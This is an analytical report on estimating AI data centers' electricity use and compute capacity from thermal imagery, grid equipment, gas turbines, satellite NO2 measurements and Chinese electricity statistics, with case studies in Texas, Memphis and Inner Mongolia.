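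Comparing thermal images from day and night helps separate the computers' heat from the sun's. Roofs and paving warm up during the day and cool down at night, whether or not there are computers inside. Cooling equipment that works around the clock stays warmer than its surroundings day and night. Its temperature still rises and falls with the air, so the analyst should look for a steady difference from an idle building nearby. If that difference is about the same at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m., the load is probably constant, though it could be constant at half of capacity. Landsat normally passes in mid-morning, when the sun has begun to warm the roofs, while HotSat-2 can take images by day and night.

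### Published images and the problem of measuring load

SatVu (2025) published a 3.5 m thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Some chillers, transformers and electrical yards stand out as active, and others look dormant. The image was about two years old at best, although the company described the activity as "near-real-time". An earlier satellite, HotSat-1, took it before the camera failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. ESA's *About HotSat-1* says that satellite worked only from June to December 2023. SatVu did not estimate the site's power in megawatts or publish operating records that would confirm which parts were running.

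One of HotSat-2's first published images is closer to the problem of watching a rival state. It showed activity at a Cuban refinery before anyone had publicly acknowledged the restart, according to ADS's *SatVu releases first light imagery from HotSat-2*. But a refinery is an easier test than a data center because parts of it are far hotter than a data center's chillers.

SynMax flew a thermal drone over the first two buildings at Abilene. Every group of heat exchangers looks warm in the images in its *Vulcan Weekly Research*, and the company calls this "definitive evidence" of AI work on Nvidia's GB200 systems. The images are strong evidence that something in the buildings was using a lot of power. They don't identify the chips, which SynMax knew from the developer's announcement, or show what the chips were doing. The bitcoin mine at Rockdale also gives off heat from its chillers. A power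 meter provides much more information than an image of the chillers. Even so, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to classify what chips are doing from their power consumption if a state were trying to hide it.

Equipment can look evenly warm in a thermal image even when the building is partly empty, because the image doesn't show how much air the fans are moving. If a hall is half full, its operator could run half the fans at full speed or all of them at half speed. Both move the same amount of air, but the second uses a quarter as much electricity. An efficient operator therefore has a reason to run every unit at low speed, and every unit will then look warm.

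Tracking one site over time could avoid part of this problem, since an analyst would only need to know whether the heat was rising or falling. HotSat-2's images are not ideal for that either. SatVu supplies pixel values on a relative scale, where zero is the coldest pixel in the image, so a chiller's value can change from one night to the next because something else in the scene got colder. Teague and colleagues also note that the satellite lacks the pair of longer wavelengths that other sensors use to correct for water vapor when measuring sea temperature. An analyst can still compare two buildings in one image, but needs a stable reference surface to compare two dates.

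Landsat has coarser pixels but a much longer record. The Pulitzer Center reports that Amenaza Roboto, a Uruguayan news outlet, used 25 years of Landsat data to show the heat signature of a data center with a maximum capacity of just 12 MW. Friedland (2025) was exploring whether Landsat 8 could help assess data centers' heat load. But a site can be warm without being busy, because replacing fields with buildings and asphalt also warms the ground.

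*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, has the same problem. According to Fortune (2026), its satellite measurements showed that land around AI data centers warmed by about 2°C on average and up to 9°C in some cases, with effects reaching about 10 km. Bisnow reports that the researchers attribute the warming to waste heat because temperatures rose sharply when the data centers began operating.

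Waste heat seems far too small to explain warming over such a wide area. If 100 MW spreads evenly over a circle with a radius of 10 km, it adds 0.3 watts per square metre, compared with roughly 200 watts of sunlight averaged over day and night. The heat is more concentrated close to the buildings, but clearing and paving the land can also warm the surface, and owners finish that work shortly before the data center opens. To isolate the effect of the computers, researchers would have to compare running data centers with finished ones that are still idle.

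### Gas turbines

Some sites generate their own electricity, and a running gas turbine is easier to recognise than a running chiller because its exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than the air. In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center commissioned a flight over Colossus 1 in Memphis, whose owner had applied for permits for only 15 turbines. Thermal images showed 33 of the site's 35 turbines giving off heat, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025).

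A drone flight in late January 2026 covered the gas plant that supplies Colossus 2 from across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that 15 of the 27 turbines were running at the time, while public records showed that the owner had used 18 since November. So one flight can miss turbines that run at other times.

A data center's computers can be running while its turbines are idle, because the site may be drawing power from the grid. At Abilene, SynMax saw fumes from only one of ten on-site generators, even though the cooling equipment of both finished buildings was warm.

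Foreign analysts could hardly repeat these flights in China. Gillies's *Inside the reporting* shows that the Southaven flight required local access. Airspace limits kept the reporter from flying high enough at a nearby park, and a resident across the street from the plant let him use her backyard. A winter storm delayed the flight by about a week, and three experts helped interpret the images. In China, analysts would have to rely on satellites, though 3.5 m pixels should be fine enough to detect something as hot as a turbine exhaust.

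### Using thermal images at Horinger

Thermal satellites can't see through cloud, although SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) promises monitoring "regardless of weather". Water droplets and ice crystals absorb the infrared radiation from the ground, so the sensor records the temperature of the cloud top instead, according to *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature Gap-Free* (2026). Thin cloud is more likely to mislead, because it makes the ground look slightly too cold without obviously spoiling the image. A Landsat satellite returns every 16 days, according to *HeatMat* (2026). If one pass in five is clear, the average wait for a usable image is 80 days, though it should be shorter in dry Inner Mongolia.

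Horinger's cooling towers are harder to assess from thermal images than Abilene's dry equipment. A tower sheds most of its heat by evaporating water, so its surfaces stay relatively cool. On a summer afternoon, a tower under heavy load can look colder than the sunlit roof around it, and an analyst might mistake it for an idle one. A clear winter night would give better contrast.

Epoch AI expects Building 2 to open around 22 December 2026. The nearly identical Building 1 in the same zone is apparently already running, so it can serve as a comparison. If Building 2's towers are much colder than Building 1's on a clear night before the opening and similar to them a month or two later, that would support Epoch AI's date. If they are still cold in the spring, Epoch AI should wait to add the 46 MW it plans to add for the building.

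## Substations, power lines and dedicated power plants

A data center can't use more electricity than its power lines and generators can deliver, so an analyst can estimate an upper limit on its load from this equipment without counting cooling units. The limit is often well above the actual load because owners build in spare capacity. At some sites, the supply equipment is a kilometre or more from the computers.

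### From the power line to the data hall

Large sites usually take their electricity from a high-voltage transmission line. Transformers in a substation lower the voltage, cables carry the power to the buildings, and smaller transformers there lower the voltage again. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a switchyard looks similar to a substation but has no transformers, because it only routes power.

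The capacity of a line depends on its voltage and on how much current its wires can carry. For one circuit,

power = √3 × voltage × current × power factor

At 1,000 amperes and a power factor close to 1, which is normal for a modern data center, a 161-kilovolt (kV) circuit of the type that serves Colossus 1 in Memphis carries about 280 MW. A 220 kV circuit, which is common in China, carries about 380 MW. Analysts can estimate the voltage from the height of the towers or follow the line back to a substation whose voltage they know. Each circuit has three conductors, so a tower with six usually carries two circuits. The current is harder to judge because thick or bundled wires can carry two or three times as much as thin ones. Analysts can't measure underground cables from imagery.

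Transformers usually give a tighter limit. From above they look like large boxes with radiators attached, and bigger ones generally have higher ratings. Utilities often install one more than the load requires, so that the site can keep running if a transformer fails:

firm capacity = (number of transformers − 1) × rating of each

If one of three 100 MW transformers is a spare, the substation can support 200 MW, but an analyst who assumes there is no spare would estimate 300 MW. At a Chinese site with an indoor substation, the analyst may have to count the circuits going in instead.

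The limit for the whole site is

maximum IT power = (grid supply + on-site generation) / peak PUE

Grid supply here means the smallest of three quantities: what the lines can carry, what the transformers can handle and what the utility has agreed to deliver.

The Stargate campus at Abilene shows how imprecise an estimate based on power supply can be. Epoch AI describes a 200 MW substation and a newer 1 GW one, and an on-site gas plant adds about 360 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.4, this combined capacity could support 1,115 MW of IT power, 35% more than the 824 MW Epoch AI gives for all eight buildings.

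In 2025 the same calculation gave a limit that looked too low. Epoch AI judged the 200 MW substation sufficient for the first two buildings, but at full load they would need 288 MW. The buildings may not have been running at full load. SynMax's drone imagery showed fumes from one of the ten gas turbines, and 200 MW from the grid plus one turbine's 36 MW would cover 82% of the full load, a normal level for AI training. The substation might also be able to deliver more than its nominal 200 MW.

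### The three substations at Colossus 1

The local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), has published unusually detailed information for a private data center about the power supply of Colossus 1. According to MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts*, the site started with the substation that had served the previous occupant, an Electrolux factory. MLGW planned to raise the substation's capacity to 50 MW by adding circuit breakers at a cost of $760,000, WREG reported. To get 150 MW, xAI needed a new substation, $1.7 million of work on a 161 kV line and approval from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies MLGW.

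In July 2024, MLGW labelled the planned substation "150 MW" on a satellite image. An image from October 2025 shows a third substation of roughly the same size, and the Federation correctly inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. MLGW (2025) had reported in May 2025 that xAI was receiving 150 MW, 8 MW through the old substation and 142 MW through the new one, and that another substation was under construction for a further 150 MW.

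This test was easy because the answer was public five months before the image was taken, and because the two substations served the same customer on the same grid. In Inner Mongolia, an analyst would have to find a substation with a known rating and then hope that a nearby one followed the same design.

The difference between 142 and 150 MW more likely reflects the contract than an imprecise method, since TVA had approved 150 MW in total and the old substation was already supplying 8 MW. The new transformers may be able to handle more. The Federation treats the difference as a sign of imprecision, but the old substation is better evidence of it. MLGW's figures for that substation were 8 MW in July 2024, 50 MW after the planned upgrade, and 8 MW actually supplied in May 2025. A few extra circuit breakers would hardly change how it looks in satellite images.

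A finished substation may also not be connected yet. Epoch AI thought the third one looked complete on 17 September 2025, but first saw cables connecting it to the building in an image from 11 February 2026. Counting it in September could have doubled the estimated grid supply up to five months early. Even now, xAI can't always draw the full amount, because it has agreed to use less power when demand on the grid is high.

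### Counting turbines

xAI made up the shortfall with gas turbines. The Federation recognises them by their round exhaust stacks and the square air filters beside them.

Counting turbines is much easier than working out their capacity, which depends on the model. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents local opponents of the project, counted at least 18 turbines in satellite images for its letter to the county, *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024). A photograph taken from the edge of the property showed that four were 16 MW machines. For the other 14, SELC used a news report's figure of 2.5 MW each, which apparently came from an X user's reading of satellite images. The total was about 100 MW.

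An aerial photograph from 31 March 2025, which SELC publicized in April, shows 35 turbines. SELC put their combined capacity at 421 MW, according to Oil & Gas Watch. The total would have been 88 MW if all 35 had been the small model and 560 MW if all had been the 16 MW model.

Even the correct total capacity is weak evidence of how much power the turbines were producing. With 200,000 chips, the facility needed roughly 340 to 390 MW at full load. If the grid was already supplying 150 MW, the turbines had to provide at most 190 to 240 MW, or 45 to 57% of their capacity. Thermal images from April showed 33 of the 35 turbines giving off heat, so most were probably running well below full output, which lets the others take over if one fails.

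A falling turbine count can also be misleading, because total capacity may still be rising. By June 2025 xAI had removed some small turbines and installed three larger ones, according to NAACP's *Elon Musk's xAI threatened with lawsuit over air pollution* (2025). Replacing six 2.5 MW turbines with three 16 MW ones, for example, would halve the count but add 33 MW.

The October 2025 image shows 12 turbines. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* also counts 12 in an image from May 2026 and puts their capacity at 198 MW. With 300 MW from the grid, the site has 498 MW. Epoch AI's estimate of 340 MW of IT power implies a facility load of 408 to 476 MW, so the supply is sufficient, but not by much. The supply also limits how high the IT estimate could plausibly be, because IT power above 415 MW would exceed it even at a peak PUE of 1.2.

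That sum should exclude batteries, because they store energy rather than generate it. Cleanview counts 119 Tesla Megapacks at the site and rates them at 120 MW, or 1 MW each, but elsewhere it lists 168 Megapacks at 324 MW, or 1.9 MW each. The lower rating presumably assumes that a unit discharges over four hours and the higher one over two. If the 119 units can deliver 120 MW for four hours, they hold about 480 megawatt-hours, enough to run the whole facility for roughly an hour. They can help the site through a grid emergency but can't support a larger cluster.

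### What the permits recorded

Primary documents don't support the Federation's claim that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and that its 35 turbines clearly violated them. According to a letter from the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), the county answered a records request on 1 August 2024 by saying it had no construction or operating applications for the address. SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* reports that the company applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025. It had started running turbines about six months earlier, according to Wittenberg (2025), *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*. The county issued the permit on 2 July 2025.

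The 35 turbines of spring 2025 exceeded the number in a permit application, and no permit had been issued yet. Fortune (2025) reported that officials said an exemption let the company run turbines for up to 364 days without a permit, but that a SELC attorney said no such exemption existed for turbines. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stated that even portable turbines require permits, according to SELC.

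In April 2026, the Shelby County Health Department's *Public Notice* (2026) announced that the owner wanted an operating permit for 12 turbines, the number visible in images the previous October, instead of 15. An analyst who relied on permits would have counted no turbines when there were 35 and 15 when there were 12.

### A power plant across the state line

An analyst who looked only at the grid connection at Colossus 2 would have missed nearly all of its power supply. A very large substation stands just west of the site, and TVA has a gas-fired power station close by. But in July 2025, as xAI prepared the building for its first cluster, MLGW (2025) said that it was supplying about 0.5 MW there and no power for the supercomputer. Cleanview reports that the site still had no utility power as of May 2026. Medium-voltage lines carry its electricity from xAI's own gas turbines in Southaven,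 Mississippi, about 1.5 km away.

The site has no grid supply, so the turbines set a fairly tight limit on how much power it can use. Cleanview counted 59 turbines in an image from 13 May 2026 and estimated their capacity at about 1.3 GW. Epoch AI's June figure of 946 MW of IT power implies a total load of 1.1 to 1.3 GW.

Cleanview's turbine count was within 4% of the state regulators' list of 15 May. The regulators knew of 57 turbines on that date and 46 on 6 May, according to the Memphis Flyer. The groups that sued the company in April had believed there were 33. By August there were 69, 50% more than in early May, so an image a few months old would have been badly out of date. Analysts also have to separate planned generators from installed ones. Mississippi had approved another 41 permanent generators totalling 1.2 GW, but none of them were there in May.

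### Measuring the exhaust from orbit

Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, and satellites can measure one of these, nitrogen dioxide, by the sunlight it absorbs. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) quantified the Southaven plant's emissions with TEMPO, a NASA instrument that scans the United States every hour in pixels of 2 by 4.5 km.

*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) tested whether the increase could have another cause. It compared nitrogen dioxide within 5 km of the turbines with levels 10 to 20 km away, weighting the outer area to match the inner one in land use, traffic and earlier pollution. In measurements from TROPOMI, a European instrument, the difference rose in 2026 by nearly four times its highest value in 2019–2025. The median change at 655 other locations was close to zero, which rules out nationwide weather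 or a revision of the satellite data as the explanation. TEMPO also showed an increase. Together these results are strong evidence that the turbines were running. Putting a roof over the turbines would not have hidden their exhaust.

It is harder to turn pollution into megawatts:

average power = nitrogen oxides per hour / nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour

The amount of nitrogen oxides emitted per megawatt-hour varies from one turbine to another. The figures in SELC's 2024 letter imply 0.155 pounds for the small turbines at Colossus 1 and about 0.38 for the large ones, so the same measured emissions could come from large turbines producing 100 MW or small ones producing 245 MW. Catalytic filters, which remove most of the nitrogen oxides, widen the range further. In late July 2026, 14 of the 69 Southaven turbines had them.

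TROPOMI, unlike TEMPO, covers China. But northern China has many coal plants and steelworks that emit the same gases, and a campus that runs on wind or grid power has no exhaust to detect. The method would be more useful there if Chinese developers bought turbines as xAI did.

### Wind and solar supply in Inner Mongolia

In Inner Mongolia, some developers connect data centers directly to wind and solar farms. At the Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, Envision is building its own wind farms, a dedicated power line and battery storage, according to Tan and colleagues. An analyst could trace such a line from the turbines to the campus, which would be much better evidence of a connection than proximity alone.

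The rated capacity of a wind farm is its output in a strong wind. Its average output is

average output = rated capacity × capacity factor

By the lower of the two earlier estimates, Galaxy's first phase needs 138 MW at full load, or 110 MW on average if it runs at 80% load. To generate that much over a year, Envision would need about 315 MW of wind turbines, nearly three times the average load, assuming a capacity factor of 35%, which is reasonable for a windy site. Solar farms have an even lower capacity factor and produce nothing at night.

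Generating enough energy over a year doesn't guarantee enough every day. To run the first phase through one windless day, Envision would need about 2,650 megawatt-hours of storage, more than five times what the Megapacks at Colossus 1 hold. Galaxy almost certainly also relies on the public grid, and Tan and colleagues describe equipment in one hall that takes its power "from the grid".

If a campus has no other power supply, a 1 GW wind farm with a 35% capacity factor limits its average load to 350 MW, or less if the campus can't store the surplus from windy days. If the campus also has a grid connection, the wind farm doesn't limit the load, because the owner can buy the rest of the power from the grid. An analyst then has to estimate the limit from the power lines and transformers.

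The farm may also supply another customer. In Chifeng, another city in Inner Mongolia, Envision built a 2 GW system of wind, solar and storage with no grid connection. A small pilot data center runs on it, but its main customer is an ammonia plant. Anyone who didn't know about the ammonia plant could mistake the data center for a gigawatt cluster.

### Coal, gas and nuclear plants near a hub

Coal, gas and nuclear plants can run close to their rated capacity day and night, so the rating is a better guide to the load they can support. A 660 MW coal unit, for example, can deliver roughly 600 MW after powering its own pumps and fans. But it is difficult to tell who receives the electricity, because most of these plants feed a grid that serves millions of customers.

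A nearby power plant is weak evidence of an AI cluster. In Memphis, DC Hub's *xAI Colossus 1* lists 16 generating units within about 50 km of the site, totaling 3,194 MW, more than ten times what the site can draw from the grid. The industrial park that houses Colossus 1 also contains a TVA gas plant and a steel mill. Ulanqab has many ferroalloy smelters, which use enormous amounts of electricity, so a new coal unit or substation there could easily be unrelated to AI.

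A power plant is much more likely to be dedicated to a data center if a power line connects them directly, the same company owns both and their construction schedules match. A nuclear plant is weak evidence of a data center. It takes five years or more to build, so planners will often have approved it before anyone proposed the data center.

Databases of power plants help an analyst check these points. Global Energy Monitor, a research organization, lists plants unit by unit with their fuel, capacity, status, equipment and coordinates. Its *Longhorn Data Center power station* covers the gas plant at Abilene and lists a 360.5 MW unit as operating and a 1,398 MW unit as "pre-construction". The second unit would nearly quintuple the plant's capacity. It may never serve OpenAI, which, according to Epoch AI, dropped a plan to expand the campus to 2.1 GW. Microsoft has since taken on a 900 MW site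 next door.

For China, such a database is probably most useful for ruling out plants. If it lists a new unit near a data-center hub as a smelter's power station, the analyst can stop treating that unit as a possible sign of an AI cluster. A plant missing from the database deserves a closer look, although small or recent plants may not be in it yet.

### How much notice each part gives

The table compares the time from the first visible or recorded step to operation. The last two rows come from Epoch AI's building timelines, and the permit date for the Abilene gas plant comes from Cleanview.

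| Project | First step | Ready | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile turbines, Colossus 1 | June 2024 (arrival) | September 2024 | 3 months |
| 150 MW substation, Colossus 1 | July 2024 (plan published) | By May 2025 | Up to 10 months |
| Gas plant, Abilene | August 2024 (permit application) | March 2026 (looked complete) | 19 months |
| Building 1, Abilene | May 2024 (land clearing) | September 2025 | 16 months |
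| Building 1, VNET Ulanqab | March 2024 (land clearing) | July 2025 | 15 months |

At Abilene, land clearing began about three months before the developer, Crusoe, applied for the gas plant's permit, so the power equipment gave no earlier warning than the data halls. But the application revealed the project's scale when satellite images could show little more than cleared ground. It described a 360 MW power plant five months before the public announcement of Stargate. In China, tenders for transformers or turbines might also reveal a project's scale before images can.

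Large transmission lines often take longer to complete than a data hall, so they can reveal a region's plans years ahead, but they are much weaker evidence of a particular customer's plans. The 200 MW substation at Abilene dates from 2022, two years before anyone cleared land for the AI campus.

Converted buildings give even less warning if they already have a strong grid connection. Colossus 1 needed mobile turbines because the factory's old substation was small. But a closed aluminium smelter can leave behind a connection of several hundred megawatts, so a developer who put a cluster there might not need a new line, substation or power plant. Analysts watching for a fast Chinese build should therefore keep a list of large closed industrial sites and check them for new cooling equipment.

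## What electricity statistics can show in a grid the size of China's

Chinese agencies publish the country's total electricity use every month, including use at sites no analyst has examined. If a large AI cluster starts running, its consumption should be included in these totals. Whether anyone could notice it depends on how large the totals are and how much they vary for other reasons.

A site that draws an average of one gigawatt all year uses

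1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh)

A facility whose total draw averages 1 GW uses 0.744 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in a 31-day month. A site with 1 GW of capacity but an average load of 80% would use less, about 7 TWh a year.

### What China publishes

The National Energy Administration (NEA) publishes the most useful series, which gives national electricity consumption two to three weeks after the end of each month. It has separate figures for agriculture, industry, services and households, and for a few fast-growing categories. One of these, "internet data services", is the closest thing to a monthly figure for data centers. China used 870.9 TWh in October 2026, 1.6% more than a year earlier, according to the NEA's *Electricity consumption up 3.7% in January–October 2026* (2026). Internet data services used 9.9 TWh of that, up 34.7%.

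The National Bureau of Statistics' monthly generation figures cover only the larger industrial producers. They generated 9,715.9 TWh in 2025, up 2.2%, according to China Information News's *Energy production grew steadily in December 2025* (2026). The NEA put consumption that year at 10,368.2 TWh, up 5.0%, according to the same newspaper's *Electricity consumption passed 10 trillion kilowatt-hours for the first time in 2025* (2026). The difference of 652.3 TWh is about what 74 one-gigawatt sites would use in a year. Rooftop solar and other small generators presumably explain most of it, so an analyst can't subtract one series from the other and treat the remainder as hidden demand.

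In July the China Electricity Council, the industry's association, forecast that electricity consumption would grow by 5 to 6% in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors in October* (2026). Growth over the first ten months was only 3.7%. If the year ends at that rate, even the low end of the forecast will be too high by about 135 TWh, roughly what fifteen one-gigawatt sites would use in a year. Comparing actual consumption with a forecast is therefore a poor way to look for one site.

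Revisions seem to be a minor problem, at least within a year. The nine-month total in the NEA's *Electricity consumption up 3.9% in January–September 2026* (2026) plus October's consumption is within 0.1 TWh of the published ten-month total.

The lack of detail in the statistics is a bigger problem. The NEA's monthly announcements don't break consumption down by province, and provincial governments publish on their own schedules. Shanghai's detailed report for 2025, for example, is dated 26 May 2026. The categories highlighted in the national figures also change. For 2025, Huanqiu's *China's annual electricity use passes 10 trillion kilowatt-hours* gives 17.0% growth for all of "information transmission, software and information technology services". The 2026 announcements highlight internet data services, which grew 40.8% over ten months. Combining the two figures in one series would show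 a surge that comes largely from the change of category.

### One gigawatt against the noise

A site is detectable in a total only if its consumption is large compared with the changes that other causes produce:

signal-to-noise ratio = site's consumption / typical change from other causes

The table compares each published figure with the consumption of a one-gigawatt site over the same period. The Shanghai figures come from a 2026 report by the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization on the city's power supply in 2025. The Ulanqab figure comes from *A crisis twenty years ago gave this small northern city its big prize in the AI era*, published in 2026 by the Chinese blog Xinghai Intelligence Bureau. The changes are calculated from the published growth rates.

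| Comparison | Size (TWh) | One-gigawatt site as a share |
|---|---|---|
| National consumption, 2025 | 10,368 | 0.08% |
| Growth in national consumption, 2025 | 494 | 1.8% |
| Fall in household use, October 2026 | 7.4 | 10% |
| Internet data services, October 2026 | 9.9 | 7.5% |
| Growth in internet data services, year to October 2026 | 2.6 | 29% |
| Shanghai's consumption, 2025 | 209 | 4.2% |
| Growth in Shanghai's consumption, 2025 | 10.5 | 83% |
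| Ulanqab's computing industry, first half of 2026 | 3.3 | 133% |

A gigawatt site is too small to detect in the national total. It would change October's growth rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the smallest change the NEA reports.

Weather affects electricity use much more than the site does. Households used 6.4% less electricity in October 2026 than a year earlier, a fall ten times as large as the site's consumption. The NEA attributes the fall to unusual heat in eastern and central China in October 2025, when people ran their air conditioners. Household use rose 23.9% that month, an increase of about 22 TWh, or as much as thirty one-gigawatt sites would use.

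An analyst can correct for temperature, but the correction would have to explain 90% of October's fall in household use to reduce the error to the size of one site. Household use is also only part of the total. *Electricity consumption up 6.9% in May 2026* (Wang, 2026) reports national growth of 6.9% in May, and the NEA's *Electricity consumption up 4.7% in January–July 2026* (2026) reports 1.7% in July. In a month with consumption as high as July's, the difference between those two rates equals the electricity use of about 70 one-gigawatt sites.

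The internet data services category is much more promising. It used 9.9 TWh in October, an average load of 13.3 GW, so a gigawatt site that started up all at once would raise it by 7.5%. But owners fill large sites in stages, and the category was already growing by an average of about 0.3 GW a month. Its load also fluctuates. It fell from 13.6 GW in September to 13.3 GW in October, perhaps because data centers need less cooling in autumn. A gigawatt added over a year would look like slightly faster growth in the industry, and the category total would not show where it was.

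### Provinces and cities

A gigawatt site would be a larger share of a province's electricity consumption than of the country's. Shanghai's consumption grew by 10.5 TWh in 2025, and a new site of that size would nearly have doubled the growth. Its load would still be hard to distinguish from the effects of weather. The city's highest winter load rose by 3 GW that year, which the commission attributes to a recovery in heating demand.

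A site would be harder to detect in Inner Mongolia because heavy industry there uses far more electricity. If the region consumes about 500 TWh a year, one site adds 1.8%. If consumption grows by 5% in a year, the site would account for roughly a third of the increase. An analyst might find that suspicious, but would need to know which industries had grown.

A gigawatt load is easy to see in a city's electricity statistics, because it would make up at least a tenth of consumption in any city that uses less than 88 TWh a year (42% of what Shanghai uses). Ulanqab also has a figure for computing alone. According to Xinghai, the city's computing industry used 3.267 TWh in the first half of 2026, up 89.5% from a year earlier. That is an average of 752 MW, up from about 397 MW.

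This figure can help check estimates from satellite images. With 221 MW of IT power, the VNET campus would draw about 250 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4 and a load of 80%. That is a third of the city's computing load, which is plausible. If the figure includes every site in the city, no single site could have averaged a gigawatt in that half-year. That is a big assumption, because a secret cluster is the kind of site local officials would leave out, and Xinghai is a secondary source.

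New sites in Ulanqab will become harder to spot as developers build more data centers there. Science and Technology Daily's *Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia: green computing becomes a core competitive strength* (2026) lists a gigawatt-scale center for ByteDance's cloud business, the DeepSeek plan and agreements for more than 5 GW in one district. If the developers build even half of this, another gigawatt will not be unusual.

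### Factories that use as much electricity

A rise of one gigawatt in a city's consumption could also come from a factory. The table shows roughly how much of each product a plant would have to make in a year to use 8.76 TWh, based on typical electricity needs.

| Product | Electricity needed | Annual output at 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 13.5 MWh per tonne | 650,000 tonnes |
| Polysilicon for solar panels | 55 MWh per tonne | 160,000 tonnes |
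| Hydrogen from water | 52 MWh per tonne | 170,000 tonnes |

China has aluminium and polysilicon plants on this scale. Hydrogen plants are easier to distinguish if they run on wind or solar power, because their load then follows the weather.

A fall in factory demand can also hide a data center's electricity use. If a smelter closes and a cluster that uses as much power opens nearby in the same year, the city's total stays flat. A China Electricity Council official told Zhou (2026), in *Household electricity use fell 6.4% in October*, that the four most energy-intensive industries used 0.8% less electricity that month than a year earlier. Manufacturing used 440.4 TWh in October, so a fall of 0.17% would offset a one-gigawatt site running at full load.

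A breakdown of a city's electricity use by industry would solve much of this problem, because smelters are counted under manufacturing and data centers under services. It would miss a data center that drew its power through a factory's meter if the utility recorded all of that power as manufacturing.

Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match to AI clusters because they also run large numbers of chips around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, the largest around 500 MW. China banned mining in 2021, so operators of a mine there would have their own reasons to disguise its electricity consumption.

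### What hourly data would add

Monthly totals don't show when customers used the electricity. A site that draws 1 GW day and night uses as much in a month as one that draws 2 GW for twelve hours a day. Hourly readings would distinguish them, and engineers summarise the difference as the load factor:

load factor = average load / highest load

Shanghai's average load in 2025 was 23.8 GW and its peak was 42.2 GW, a load factor of 57%. Demand there rises on hot afternoons and falls at night. A cluster during a long training run has a load factor much closer to 100%, since the chips run through the night and only the cooling load changes with the weather. Inference load varies more with user activity, although an operator can fill the quiet hours with other work.

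A flat load adds as much to demand at 4 a.m. as at 4 p.m. An analyst with hourly data for a city could therefore look for one at night, when air conditioners and offices use less power and total demand varies less from day to day. But smelters, chip factories and mines also run all night. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, a large flat load doesn't identify a site as an AI data center.

Readings from a single feeder (a line from a substation to one customer or a small group) would be much better because they would give the site's consumption directly, without the rest of the city. Readings taken every second might even help distinguish training from mining. Chips in a training run tend to compute at the same time and then wait while they exchange results, so their power draw can jump up and down within seconds. Mining chips work independently, so their combined draw shouldn't jump in this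 way. Batteries can smooth out the jumps, so a steady draw wouldn't rule out training.

Government policy may make Chinese data centers harder to recognise in hourly data. *Electricity consumption up 5.3% in the first half of the year* (Wang, 2026) reports that NEA head Wang Hongzhi wants computing jobs that can wait to move to hours that suit the grid. A cluster that slowed down every evening would have a lower load factor, even if it only did training.

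### Why totals for data centers disagree

China has no single official figure for data center electricity use. Computing centers used 170 TWh in 2025, or 1.6% of national consumption, according to China Youth Daily's *Computing will add over 100 billion kilowatt-hours of demand a year* (2026). The National Energy Administration's internet data services category was less than half as large, at about 78 TWh. That estimate starts with the 63.4 TWh implied by the category's growth rates for the first ten months of 2025 and assumes that November and December resembled October.

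The most likely reason is that the category covers businesses that sell data services, while many data centers belong to other kinds of organizations. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that the state telecom carriers own a third of national data-center capacity. If the NEA counts all the carriers' data centers under telecommunications, that could account for about 57 of the missing 92 TWh. Data centers owned by banks, universities and government offices might account for much of the rest. A cluster in a military or state laboratory could be missing from the category for the same reason.

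Scaling up from Ulanqab gives a lower figure than either. Xinghai puts the city at 8.7% of China's computing capacity. If the city also used 8.7% of the computing industry's electricity, the industry would have used 38 TWh nationwide in the first half of 2026, less than the 49.4 TWh the NEA reports for internet data services alone. The calculation underestimates the national total because Ulanqab's data centers are newer than average and need little cooling, so they get more computing out of each kilowatt-hour.

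Forecasts differ even more from the monthly data. China Youth Daily reports that Tan Hongjiang, an NEA official, expects computing to use 800 TWh in 2030, with demand growing by more than 100 TWh a year. Demand from internet data services is currently growing by only about 31 TWh a year. Either Tan expects much faster growth soon, or most of the growth is happening in data centers outside that category. If the forecast is right, a gigawatt site's share of the electricity used for computing will fall from 5% in 2025 to about 1% in 2030.

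### Why outsiders rarely get better data

Some countries publish much more than China does. Ireland's statistics office, the CSO, adds up the meter readings of data centers and publishes the total for each quarter. The data centers used 1.99 TWh in the last quarter of 2025, an average of about 900 MW. A new gigawatt site would more than double that, and the increase would be obvious within months.

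Equivalent readings exist in China. At a campus in Ulanqab run by the company Zhongjin Data, a meter shows in real time how much power arrives over a dedicated 16-kilometre line from a wind farm. The operations manager pointed to the screen during an interview with Science and Technology Daily, but the newspaper printed only an annual figure of 848 gigawatt-hours, an average of 97 MW. That figure helps estimate the size of one campus, but the company chose what to disclose.

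Foreigners who ask for more data face legal obstacles. China's Data Security Law of 2021 restricts the export of "important data", and since July 2023 a revised Counter-Espionage Law has treated illegally acquiring data related to national security as espionage. Either law could easily cover detailed grid records. Also in 2023, Wind, a Shanghai seller of financial and business data, cut some foreign customers off from parts of its service. Wasil and colleagues assume that a government monitoring a rival's energy use would have to obtain grid data by espionage or install its own measuring devices.

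Another weakness of published totals as evidence about a rival is that the rival compiles them. Wasil and colleagues mention economists who compared China's reported economic growth with its electricity consumption and suspected that officials had exaggerated the growth. The comparison was useful because officials had less reason to falsify the electricity figures. They would have a reason to falsify them if they learned that foreign governments were using them to look for AI clusters.

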